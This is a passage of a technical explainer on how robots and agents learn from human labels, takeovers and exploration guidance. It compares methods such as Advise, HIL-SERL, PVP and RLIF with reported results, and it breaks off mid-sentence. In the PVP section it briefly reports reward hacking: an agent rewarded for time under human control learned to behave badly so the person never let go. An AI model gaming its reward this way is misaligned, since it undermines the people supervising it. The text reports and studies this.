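A recommendation leaves the final choice to the agent, so the agent needs a rule for weighing the advice against its own experience. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced such a rule, called Advise. A person labels an action "right" or "wrong" after the agent takes it, much as a trainer does with TAMER. Advise treats each label as evidence about whether the action was the best one available, not as a reward.

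Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If the person is right 80% of the time and has given two more approvals than disapprovals, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. As with two readings of the lever in the swapped corridor, each approval multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so two give odds of 16 to 1. Only the difference matters, so twelve approvals and ten disapprovals count the same as two approvals. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the result is always 50%.

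This formula looks at one action at a time and starts from even odds. Griffith and colleagues then assume that each state has exactly one optimal action, which makes labels on the other actions relevant too:

π_F(a) ∝ C^(Δ for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

The symbol ∝ means the results are scaled to add to 1, and π_F is the policy that the feedback alone supports. With two actions and no labels for left, two net approvals for right again give right a probability of 94%. One "wrong" for left raises this to 98%. If the robot can also stay where it is, two approvals for right and no other labels give 89%, because there are more alternatives.

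The agent also forms a policy from the environment reward, π_R. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single number. The agent draws a value for every action many times and counts how often each action comes out highest. This gives a probability that each action is optimal, which can be multiplied by the probability from the feedback:

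π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Suppose the person's labels make right 94% likely to be optimal in cell 1.

| Probability of right from the agent's own experience | Combined probability of right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 1% | 14% |

An agent with no preference among actions follows the person, while one with strong evidence of its own mostly ignores two labels from that person. Multiplying the two sources is correct if their errors are independent. In practice, Bayesian Q-learning becomes confident too quickly, so its exploration had to be adjusted by hand.

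Advise can't create a positive circuit because labels never enter the return. Repeated mistakes are more dangerous, because the formula assumes that the person knows the best action and gives wrong labels only at random. Someone who believes that the goal is in cell 0 might say "right" ten times for going left from cell 1. At C = 0.8, Advise would then put the odds in favour of left at about a million to one, and the robot would need very strong evidence to favour another action.

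Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road. A simulated human labelled actions using a list of the best action in every state. The researchers scored the reward collected over 300 episodes on a scale where 0 matches an agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. When the simulated human labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. When it labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, the scores were 0.13 and 0.22. Even when labels were rare, or barely better than chance, Advise never did noticeably worse than the agent without feedback.

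A designer has to estimate C, and overestimating it has different effects from underestimating it. When labels were 80% reliable, an estimate of 55% wasted most of their benefit. An estimate of 100% made learning faster than the correct value did in these two games. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can still lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. If the agent assumes that labels are perfect, one wrong label rules out the best action until another label contradicts it. The tests did not include reaction delays.

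Later versions let people express more than "right" or "wrong". Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, used 1,935 examples of players explaining their moves in Frogger. One neural network learned to write advice for a given screen, and another learned to turn the advice and the screen into a score for each action. The system combines these scores with those of an agent that learns from the environment reward:

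combined score = α × advice score + (1 − α) × agent's score

The weight α falls in steps during training and reaches zero after about 6,000 of the 10,500 episodes, so the finished agent relies on its own experience. The advised agent quickly learned a reasonable policy, while one without advice struggled to reach the goal for the first 3,000 episodes. When the only rewards were for reaching the goal and for dying, the unadvised agent learned to avoid risk by doing nothing. People had supplied all the explanations beforehand, so nobody had to watch either agent.

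Advise also gives every label the same reliability, though a person may be sure about one move and guessing about another. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let each piece of advice carry its own uncertainty. An adviser divides a total of 1 between belief that an action is good, disbelief and uncertainty. The system converts this into a probability:

probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

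In the paper's example, a car crossing a frozen lake has four possible moves, so each has a base rate of 0.25. An adviser who is certain that a move leads into a hole gives it a probability of 0. An adviser who knows nothing assigns all the weight to uncertainty, which gives 0.25, the same as having no advice. An adviser who splits the weight equally between belief in the move and uncertainty gives it a probability of 0.625.

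The system calculates the uncertainty from the distance between the adviser and the cell they are describing, so advisers don't have to estimate it. This assumes that people know more about what is near them. Dagenais and David tested the method with simulated and human advisers and found that even uncertain advice increased the agent's reward and made its exploration more efficient.

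## How do robots learn from a person who takes over the controls?

A person can take over and steer the robot for several steps, rather than vetoing or recommending single actions. This gets the robot out of trouble and gives it an example of how to recover. The aim is for the robot to eventually work alone, unlike in shared autonomy, where the person stays at the controls permanently.

Luo, Xu and colleagues describe a typical procedure in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A person watches a robot arm practise a task. When the arm gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from, the person moves a 3D mouse, and their commands replace the robot's. Once the arm is back on course, they let go and the robot continues. They may take over several times in one attempt. A program stores both the robot's steps and the person's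 in a replay buffer, a collection of past experience that the learning algorithm repeatedly samples.

Suppose the corridor robot moves right from cell 1 to cell 2, moves back, and is about to move left into the hole. The person takes over for one step and moves it right. The robot then moves right twice by itself and reaches the goal. The buffer now holds five moves, one of them the person's.

### Four ways to use the same takeover

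The robot can simply imitate the person. HG-DAgger, a method from 2018, keeps only the human actions and trains the policy to make them more likely, by minimising

−log π(a_H | s)

where a_H is the person's action in state s. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, explain why takeovers suit imitation. A robot that has only copied demonstrations makes small errors, drifts into situations the demonstrations never covered, and then makes larger errors. Takeovers provide examples from those situations. But imitation gives the robot no way to become better than the person.

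HIL-SERL, the system that Luo, Xu and colleagues built, treats the person's steps as off-policy experience and learns from a task reward. A program trained on about 1,200 images recognises when the task is complete and gives a reward only then. For every step in the buffer, whoever took it, the system moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action from the robot's current policy. The system keeps a second buffer for human experience only, which starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and draws half of each training batch from it. Even if the person steers for only 5% of the steps, more than half of what the robot trains on is therefore human.

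Neither method uses the fact that the person rejected what the robot was about to do. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use it in place of a task reward. Their method, PVP, sets the value of the person's action to +1 and the value of the replaced action, a_R, to −1, by minimising

(Q(s, a_H) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_R) + 1)²

It then spreads these values to the other steps with the usual Q-learning target without the reward term, γ max Q(s′, ·). Peng and colleagues had first considered a reward of +1 for each step under human control. A robot trained this way learned nothing useful, because it could earn the most reward by behaving badly constantly so that the person never let go of the controls.

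RLIF bases its reward only on the timing of the takeover. The robot's last move before the person steps in gets a reward of −1, and every other move gets 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that avoids takeovers. The person's steering also goes into the buffer, but it doesn't have to be good. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid that situation rather than copy the braking.

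| Method | What it takes from the corridor run | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person's move | Go right in cell 1 |
| HIL-SERL | All five moves and the reward of 10 | Right is worth 8.1, 9 and 10 in cells 1, 2 and 3, and left is worth 7.29 in cell 2 |
| PVP | +1 for the person's move, −1 for the move it replaced | Right is better than left in cell 1 |
| RLIF | −1 for the robot's last move before the takeover | Don't turn back in cell 2 |

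The robot never carried out the move left from cell 1, so only PVP learns anything about it. But with no task reward, PVP's values rise near places where the person has taken over, not near the goal. After this one run, turning back in cell 2 is worth about 0.9, because it leads to a cell with a value of 1, while going on towards the goal is worth 0. The person would have to take over again in cell 2 to correct this. In RLIF, reaching the goal earns 0, and so does any loop that the person tolerates, so the person has to step in when the robot wastes time as well as when it is in danger.

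### Learning from people who judge better than they steer

Peng and colleagues had people use a keyboard to train agents to drive in a simulator with heavy traffic. With PVP, the agent reached its destination in 86% of test episodes after people supplied 14,600 steps of driving, compared with 4.5% after 39,000 steps with HG-DAgger. When the researchers stopped PVP from spreading values to unlabelled steps, success fell to 22%. They assume the person drives well, and report that poor driving damages learning.

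RLIF doesn't need that assumption. Its experiments used simulated humans who steered badly but could still recognise a mistake. In the table below, a score of 100 matches a good reference policy, and the last column shows results when the takeovers came at random moments.

| Task | Simulated human's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |
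| Walking robot | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

HG-DAgger stayed close to the level of its poor teachers, while RLIF far surpassed them. Random takeovers gave much worse results, so most of the useful information was in the timing. Luo, Dong and colleagues also derive a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the person's judgement, shortfall of the person's steering) + δε / (1 − γ)

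Here δ is how bad an action must look before the person steps in, and ε measures how often the policy disagrees with the person. The corresponding limit for HG-DAgger's family of methods contains only the steering term. RLIF therefore depends on the person's judgement being good, and its results worsened when the researchers made that judgement worse.

A real person then used RLIF to train a robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance. After 20 minutes of training, the arm succeeded every time.

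### HIL-SERL on real robots

HIL-SERL has been influential because it did so well on hard physical tasks. Luo, Xu and colleagues compared it with HG-DAgger, which received the same number of training episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Most success rates come from 100 trials.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
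| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL also succeeded every time at assembling a shelf, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Across all the tasks, imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%. HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation, because discounting rewards a quick finish and imitation only reproduces the person's pace.

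To measure what the takeovers contributed, the researchers removed them and gave the robot 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to 0% on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100% for flipping the object, a movement so quick that a person can hardly intervene. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot failed at all three tasks.

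### How HIL-SERL did in later tests

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *BEE* (2026) each report that a new system improved greatly on HIL-SERL. All three papers also tested SiLRI, an intermediate method introduced in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

| New system | Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | New system's result |
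|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| OHP-RL | Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| OHP-RL | Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |
| ReF-HIL | Pushing a T-shaped block | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| ReF-HIL | Unscrewing a cap | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% |
| ReF-HIL | Meshing a gear | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% |
| ReF-HIL | Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
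| ReF-HIL | Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| BEE | Hanging up a snack packet | – | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| BEE | Placing a bowl (simulated) | – | 0% | 0% | 90% |

HIL-SERL's perfect record doesn't carry over to every task and training budget. It did worse than HG-DAgger on all five ReF-HIL tasks, reversing the original result. Zhao and colleagues also found that it did worse on three of four tasks and tied on the other. They attribute HG-DAgger's strong early performance to a larger space of possible movements. Their objects could move up to 30 centimetres in each direction and the arm could rotate freely, whereas earlier tests allowed less than 10 centimetres. A robot that learns from rare rewards has to search that whole space, while one that imitates a person can copy the person's actions without searching.

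Training time matters too. BEE's developers allowed 70 live episodes for the snack packet and 25 for the bowl, which they say is far too few for HIL-SERL and SiLRI because those systems learn their policies from scratch. BEE starts with a large pretrained model. Each new system's developers also ran the comparisons themselves, so the size of each lead is less certain than the general pattern.

OHP-RL adds a preference to HIL-SERL's kind of learning. After a takeover, it pulls the policy towards the person's action and pushes it away from the action the person replaced. A learned weight between 0 and 1, the gate, sets how hard it pulls in each state. The target for the gate is

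1 / (1 + e^−(Q(s, a_H) − Q(s, a_π)))

where a_π is what the robot would do now. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with action values in place of clip rewards. With the corridor's true values, a person who moves right in cell 1 when the robot would go left gets a weight of almost 1. A person who mistakenly turns back in cell 3 gets 0.13. In states without takeovers, training pushes the gate towards 0.

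On the bell task, a fixed weight of 0.5 lowered success from 100% to 76%. With a gate trained towards 0.5 after takeovers and towards 0 elsewhere, the robot still succeeded in 100% of attempts but took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Comparing action values therefore improved the robot's speed in this test but not its success rate.

ReF-HIL changes how the robot estimates values. In the corridor, Q-learning needed three successful walks before any value reached cell 1, and the delay is worse in a robot task of several hundred steps. ReF-HIL trains a separate reference policy and its values on successful human experience. It then penalises the robot's own value estimate for the reference policy's action whenever that estimate falls below the reference value. It also lowers the values of up to ten of the last robot actions before each takeover.

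Its second component, the "action fence", marks out the actions that resemble what people did in similar states. Inside the fence, the robot maximises value and pays nothing for differing from the person. Outside it, ReF-HIL replaces the action's estimated value with

value of the reference action − (step cost + distance from the reference action²)

which pulls the policy back. When the researchers added an imitation penalty inside the fence, success at cable routing after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%, in one training run of each kind.

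ReF-HIL reached 90% success on its five tasks in 18 to 63 minutes. Removing the reference values cut success at cable routing from 95% to 47%, and removing the fence cut it to 77%. In gear assembly, however, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the time, so the person's habits can also limit a robot's performance.

### When the steering is unreliable

A person's corrections can be good in one part of a task and poor in another. Zhao and colleagues measured this in a task where a robot hangs a decorative knot on a hook. Over 20 demonstrations, people picked up the knot in much the same way, but their movements varied widely when they tried to hang it.

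SiLRI uses this variation to decide how closely to imitate. A neural network learns the average human action in each state and how much human actions vary there. The robot's policy then minimises

(−Q + λ × distance from the average human action²) / (1 + λ)

The weight λ depends on the state. It rises when the robot's action differs from the average human action by more than a set tolerance, which is wider in states where people act inconsistently. At λ = 0 only the action value counts, and at λ = 9 imitation has nine-tenths of the total weight.

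SiLRI reached 90% success about 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, in at most half the time. After an hour, it had learned to hang the knot every time. HG-DAgger's success rate on the knot task fell to 40% as more clumsy corrections entered its training data. Zhao and colleagues also had a skilled and an unskilled operator train robots to push a T-shaped block. SiLRI averaged about 74% success across the two operators, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied more. However, there was only one run per operator.

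BEE takes this down to individual joints. It starts with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model stays fixed, and a small policy learns to adjust its proposals. Another network predicts how a person would correct each proposal and how much those corrections vary in each dimension of movement. The adjusted action has to satisfy

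average over dimensions of (distance from the predicted correction² / predicted variance) ≤ a set limit

In a task where a robot plugs in a phone charger, human corrections varied about three times as much on the least consistent joint as on the most consistent one. The same deviation therefore counts about one-ninth as much on the least consistent joint, which leaves the robot freer to find a better movement there.

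BEE averaged 91.2% success over four tasks, compared with 38.8% for the model it started from and 57.5% for RLT, a method that adjusts the same kind of model but treats all dimensions alike. Part of BEE's lead over RLT comes from learning faster, since RLT rose from 58% to 97% on the charger task when it had about three times as much data. Plain imitation of corrections lowered the original model's success on this task from 90% to 63%. The figures for the charger task and a cloth-aligning task cover only the final, most precise phase.

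SiLRI and BEE both treat consistency as a sign of quality, but a person can be consistently wrong. Mo and colleagues tested a similar case in the sandbag task by having the operator steer the arm away to a safe area at every takeover, instead of back towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%. OHP-RL, which can give less weight to a correction whose value looks low, fell from 68% to 52%.

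### When the timing is unreliable

RLIF depends on when the person steps in, and people react slowly and inconsistently. Suppose the corridor robot wrongly turns back in cell 3, then correctly goes right again in cell 2. A person who reacts one step late takes over after the second move, so RLIF penalises the correct move.

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of interventions varies. Two operators watched each of 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would have intervened. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. COACH corrects for reaction time by shifting feedback back a fixed number of steps, but no fixed shift can correct for delays that vary this much. ReF-HIL's window of ten actions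 covers one second at its robot's control rate, so it would also miss the longest delays.

GAINS gives a reward of +10 for success and −1 for the move before a takeover, without trying to infer which action the person meant. It learns the whole range of returns that might follow an action instead of only the average. The robot samples several candidate actions and chooses the one with the highest average return over the lowest 70% of its possible returns.

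Suppose one action always returns 8, while another returns 10 four times out of five and otherwise leads to a takeover and a return of 1. The second has the higher average, 8.2. But the average of its lowest 70% of outcomes is only about 7.4, so the robot chooses the first.

On a simulated task of pushing boxes into place, GAINS reached 94% success, well ahead of both RLIF and HIL-SERL. Without its cautious choice of actions, success dropped by 13.4% and the robot broke safety limits 28 more times during training. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene but trained programs steered the robot, which isolates the effect of timing. On two real-world tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, people decided when to intervene and also steered, and GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly on the plug, probably because the operator couldn't see the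 contact point well enough to intervene at the right moment.

### How much attention takeovers require

The usual measure of human effort is the intervention rate, the share of steps during which the person steers. With HIL-SERL, takeovers were long at first, then became shorter and rarer, and the rate eventually reached 0%. With HG-DAgger, the rate didn't fall consistently. Over all of training, people steered BEE for 12% of the steps on the charger task, 17% on the snack packet and 65% on the cloth, compared with 23%, 62% and 85% for RLT.

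How the person intervenes also affects how soon they can stop intervening. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. The researchers warn against repeatedly steering the robot for long stretches until the task succeeds, because its value estimates then become too high, which can make training unstable. Zhao and colleagues found that correcting every minor mistake made the policy depend on help, so they gave their operators written rules about when to step in.

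The robot's behaviour also affects the operator. Peng and colleagues removed random exploration from PVP because people found jittery driving tiring to supervise. In another driving simulator, a version of PVP with random actions needed 12,300 steps of human driving instead of 6,600, and succeeded in 20% of tests instead of 73%. Operators rated PVP 4.7 out of 5 for freedom from stress, and HG-DAgger 3.2.

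Even when the intervention rate is zero, a person has to keep watching in case the robot needs help. The ten HIL-SERL tasks with live corrections took 21.5 hours of training in total. A program trained to block catastrophic actions can relieve a person who only has to prevent catastrophes, but a takeover also requires someone who knows how to do the task.

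## Can a person guide exploration without changing what the agent finally learns?

Unlike a person who takes over the controls, one who guides exploration only has to suggest something worth trying. The robot tries it and learns from the result, while its reward function stays the same. If the robot uses tabular Q-learning and keeps trying every action in every state, even bad suggestions can't change the values it eventually learns.

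Q-learning moves each Q-table entry it updates towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·), and the environment determines the reward r and the next state s′ regardless of who chose the action. So a person guiding exploration can influence which entries the agent updates, and how often, but not the values those updates lead to.

Updates made in any order also reduce the table's errors. Suppose no entry in the original corridor's table is wrong by more than E, and η = 1. The highest entry for the next cell is wrong by at most E, and the discount shrinks that to 0.9E. So every entry the robot updates ends up wrong by at most 0.9E. Once it has tried both moves in all three cells, the same limit holds for the whole table. A table that starts at zero has a largest error of 10, and 22 rounds of trying every move in every cell bring that error below 1. When outcomes are random, the learning rate also has to fall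 gradually, so that lucky and unlucky results average out.

The guidance must therefore still let the agent try other actions. A designer can give advised actions a bonus that applies only when the agent compares its options, which is called action biasing. PIES does this with a bonus that fades. Another option is control sharing, where the agent takes the advised action on a fixed share of steps.

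### How much guidance can save

Suppose the goal is at cell 100 instead of cell 4. The hole is still at cell 0 and the robot still starts in cell 1. Let h(i) be the probability of reaching the goal before the hole from cell i, so h(0) = 0 and h(100) = 1. A robot that moves at random goes each way half the time:

h(i) = ½h(i − 1) + ½h(i + 1)

Each cell's probability is the average of its neighbours', so the probability rises by the same amount from each cell to the next. It rises from 0 at cell 0 to 1 at cell 100, so h(i) = i/100. From cell 1, the robot reaches the goal 1% of the time.

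Now a person keeps saying "go right". The robot obeys on half its steps and moves at random on the others, so it goes right with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾:

h(i) = ¼h(i − 1) + ¾h(i + 1)

Rearranging this gives

h(i + 1) − h(i) = ⅓ [h(i) − h(i − 1)]

Each rise is now a third of the one before. The first rise is h(1) itself, because h(0) = 0, and the 100 rises have to add up to 1:

h(1) × (1 + ⅓ + ⅑ + …) = 1

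The sum in brackets is almost exactly 1.5, so h(1) is 1/1.5, or about 67%.

On average, the random robot needs 100 episodes and 9,900 steps to reach the goal for the first time, while the guided robot needs 1.5 episodes and about 200 steps. The first success updates only cell 99, and Q-learning may need up to 99 successes to carry the reward back to cell 1. That would take about 9,900 episodes without guidance and about 150 with it.

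Bad advice has the opposite effect. If the person keeps saying "go left", each rise is three times the one before, and h(1) drops to about 4 in 10⁴⁸. The convergence proof still applies, because a robot that ran forever would reach the goal infinitely often, but no real robot could run long enough to benefit.

### When guidance leaves a bias

Because SARSA is on-policy, its values include the effect of any guidance. Suppose cell 0 of the five-cell corridor holds a prize of 6 instead of a hole, and a mistaken person sends the robot left on half its steps in every cell. Going right from cell 1 is still best, with a value of 8.1, and Q-learning still learns that value. SARSA's estimate for going right is only about 5.6, because it includes the person's interference on the way to the goal, so the robot takes the prize of 6. Both the guidance and the robot's own random moves have to fade before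 SARSA can learn the better plan.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee even for off-policy learners, because changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for similar ones. For example, a network that can only give cells 1 and 2 of the original corridor the same estimate can't match both true values for going left, −10 and 7.29. It settles on an average weighted by how often each cell appears in the data. With equal numbers of examples, the average is about −1.4. If guidance keeps the robot away from cell 1, so that 90% of the examples come from cell 2, the average rises to about 5.6, and the network gives a positive value to moving into the hole.

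### When people use reward to point ahead

People don't always keep guidance separate from reward. Thomaz and Breazeal studied how people teach using Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which players train a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot used Q-learning, and players could reward or punish it as it worked. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) found that players used the reward signal both to judge past actions and to point to what the robot should do next.

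A learner that treats every reward as a judgement of its last move can learn the wrong move when a person uses a reward to guide its next one. Suppose the corridor robot turns back from cell 3 to cell 2, and the person gives a reward of 2 to mean "now go right". Q-learning credits the reward to the move left, so the entry for going left from cell 3 rises from 8.1 to 10.1, above the 10 for entering the goal.

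Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that players could guide it separately. As Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe the method, the player points out an object on the screen and the robot tries actions that lead to it. The robot needs a model of its environment to find those actions. In a second user study, this guidance significantly improved learning on several measures.

Follow-up studies with about 200 people included modified versions of the game. Some players had also been using reward to encourage the robot, and they did this less when they had a separate button for encouragement. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also observed, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, that players changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how Sophie learned. A designer therefore can't assume that a person will use a signal the same way throughout training.

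### Comparisons that choose where to explore

Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), which Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, introduced, keeps human answers out of the agent's objective altogether. A person sees two situations that the robot has already reached and says which is closer to the goal. The system fits a distance estimate f to these answers with the Bradley-Terry model. It then picks one of the situations as a starting point for exploration, with probability

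P(s) ∝ e^(−αf(s))

The robot uses what it has already learned to return to that situation, then acts at random for a while to find new ones. The setting α controls how much the system relies on the estimate. At α = 0, the system doesn't use the person's input and picks uniformly.

Suppose the robot has reached cells 1 to 10 of the long corridor, and the estimated distances are correct. With α = 1, the robot starts exploring from cell 10 about 63% of the time, compared with 10% at α = 0. If the person's answers reverse the order of the cells, it starts from cell 10 about once in 13,000 tries.

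The policy learns from the robot's own movements. Suppose the robot tries to reach the goal but gets only from cell 1 to cell 3. The attempt has failed, but it is a good example of how to reach cell 3. HuGE relabels every stretch of experience in this way, with a situation the robot actually reached as the goal g, and trains the policy to maximise

log π(a | s, g)

This formula does not use the person's comparisons. Wrong comparisons send the robot to unhelpful places, but it still learns correctly how to reach them.

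Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks with a simulated human answering the questions. They compared it with a method that turns comparisons into a reward, and with hindsight learning alone. The table gives the average remaining distance from the goal over four runs, on a different scale for each task.

| Task | HuGE | Comparisons used as reward | No human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
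| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| Pushing round obstacles | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.72 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.87 |

HuGE eventually did about as well as a version that always knew the best place to explore from. The reward-based method also used a different learning algorithm, PPO, so its poor results don't come only from how it used the comparisons. PPO with a detailed programmed reward did slightly better than HuGE in the maze but much worse on block stacking and castle building.

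The researchers then asked 109 people in 13 countries to help train a simulated robot arm to open two cabinets and a microwave. The volunteers needed no expertise and could answer at any time of day. Giving the suggested 30 answers took less than two minutes on average. Their 2,678 answers trained the robot better than the simulated human's answers did, and better than 1,670 answers from four people. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, so they may have been more careful than anonymous workers.

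HuGE also trained a real robot to draw the letter U with 150 answers over six hours, and to pick up and place objects with about 130 answers over 20 to 30 hours. Both policies started from five demonstrations.

Torne and colleagues state that the policy still converges when answers are wrong, but they support this with experiments, not a proof. In the four-room task, adding noise to the simulated human's distances slowed learning, but the robot still found the goal. It also found the goal when the answers stopped partway through training. Asking for five answers at a time worked about as well as 100, while asking for only one was much worse.

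### Directions, uncertain advice and a single demonstration

In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, people judge where the robot has got to. They can also say how to improve its last action, for example "more to the left". *CueLearner* uses this relative feedback to train a model φ, which predicts the correction a person would give. The model then adjusts the agent's proposed action several times:

new action = action + φ(state, action)

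Suppose a walking robot proposes a direction 40 degrees too far to the right, and each correction is 20 degrees. The model turns the proposal left twice and then predicts that no more correction is needed. It corrects proposals only in every second episode, so the robot also explores alone, and the guidance stops after a set number of episodes. An off-policy learner trains on all the experience.

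Most tests of CueLearner used programs as trainers. In a billiards task, 500 to 1,000 labels cut the number of training steps by about a third. Marking actions as good or bad took five times as many labels for the same gain. In a navigation task whose only rewards were for reaching the goal or hitting something, the agent failed to learn without guidance, but 350 to 500 labels were enough for CueLearner. Just 50 to 100 demonstrated actions were also enough, probably because walking straight towards the goal was already a good strategy.

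The developers then gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy steered a real four-legged robot through obstacle courses after training only in simulation. They also tried leaving a correction model on after training, and with about 500 labels it made the robot pass obstacles on a chosen side 96% of the time. This correction changes the robot's behaviour for as long as it stays on, so the cut-off is essential if the model is meant only to guide exploration.

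Advice can also act once, before the agent starts learning. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) used their earlier method of combining belief with uncertainty to set an agent's initial policy. The agent had to cross a 12-by-12 frozen lake in which 20% of the cells were holes, and one of the researchers gave advice on 5% or 10% of the cells. The agent then learned from the environment reward with an on-policy method, which could gradually override the advice. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, so the total reward is the number of successful crossings in 10,000 attempts. The table shows averages over 30 runs.

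| Uncertainty assigned to the advice | Advice on 10% of cells | Advice on 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The agent without advice succeeded 698 times. The gains from advice were statistically significant only up to an uncertainty of 0.4. The adviser knew the whole map, and the researchers set the uncertainty artificially, so the experiment varied the weight of good advice and didn't test bad advice. Bad advice could do lasting harm at an uncertainty of 0, because the method can then give an action a probability of 0. The agent would never try that action, so it could never discover that the advice was wrong.

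A recorded demonstration can also guide exploration without a person watching. Liu et al. built AutoSERL to do this for robot arms. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, the system moves it to a nearby point further along. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. All guidance ends once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

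AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer. SERL, HIL-SERL's predecessor, had 20 demonstrations and the same training time but no guidance during training, and it succeeded at most 20 times out of 50 on any task. HIL-SERL, with live human corrections, also succeeded in all 50 attempts on every task. AutoSERL reached this result sooner on the three hanging tasks (35 minutes instead of 70 for a spoon), took the same time on two others, and took longer to insert a USB plug (8 minutes instead of 6). AutoSERL needed no live corrections, but a person still had to mark which attempts succeeded.

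Guidance can harm an off-policy learner with a neural network if it goes on too long. When Liu et al. never switched the guidance off in the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell. They attribute this to the robot relying on corrections and to the system wrongly treating small movements as being stuck. Ending the guidance too early also made results worse. With the normal cut-off, the robot could improve on its guide. In plug insertion, it learned a 54-step path from a 99-step demonstration.

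### Hints for problems a language model can't solve

Training a language model on difficult mathematics presents the same problem as the long corridor. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the group. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of eight attempts will include a success only 0.8% of the time.

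*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced one of the eight attempts with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, so the guide is a stronger model rather than a person. The guide's influence depends on how many of the learner's own seven attempts are correct.

| Learner's correct attempts | Advantage of the guide's solution | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
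|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

The guidance fades for each problem as the learner gets better at it. But the method also trains the learner to reproduce the guide's words, which can leave a bias. An exact off-policy correction would divide by the probability that DeepSeek-R1 gave each word. Yan and colleagues set that probability to 1 for convenience, so their correction is not exact. They also found that the learner copied words it already considered likely and neglected unfamiliar ones. To counter this, they multiplied the training signal for a word with probability p by

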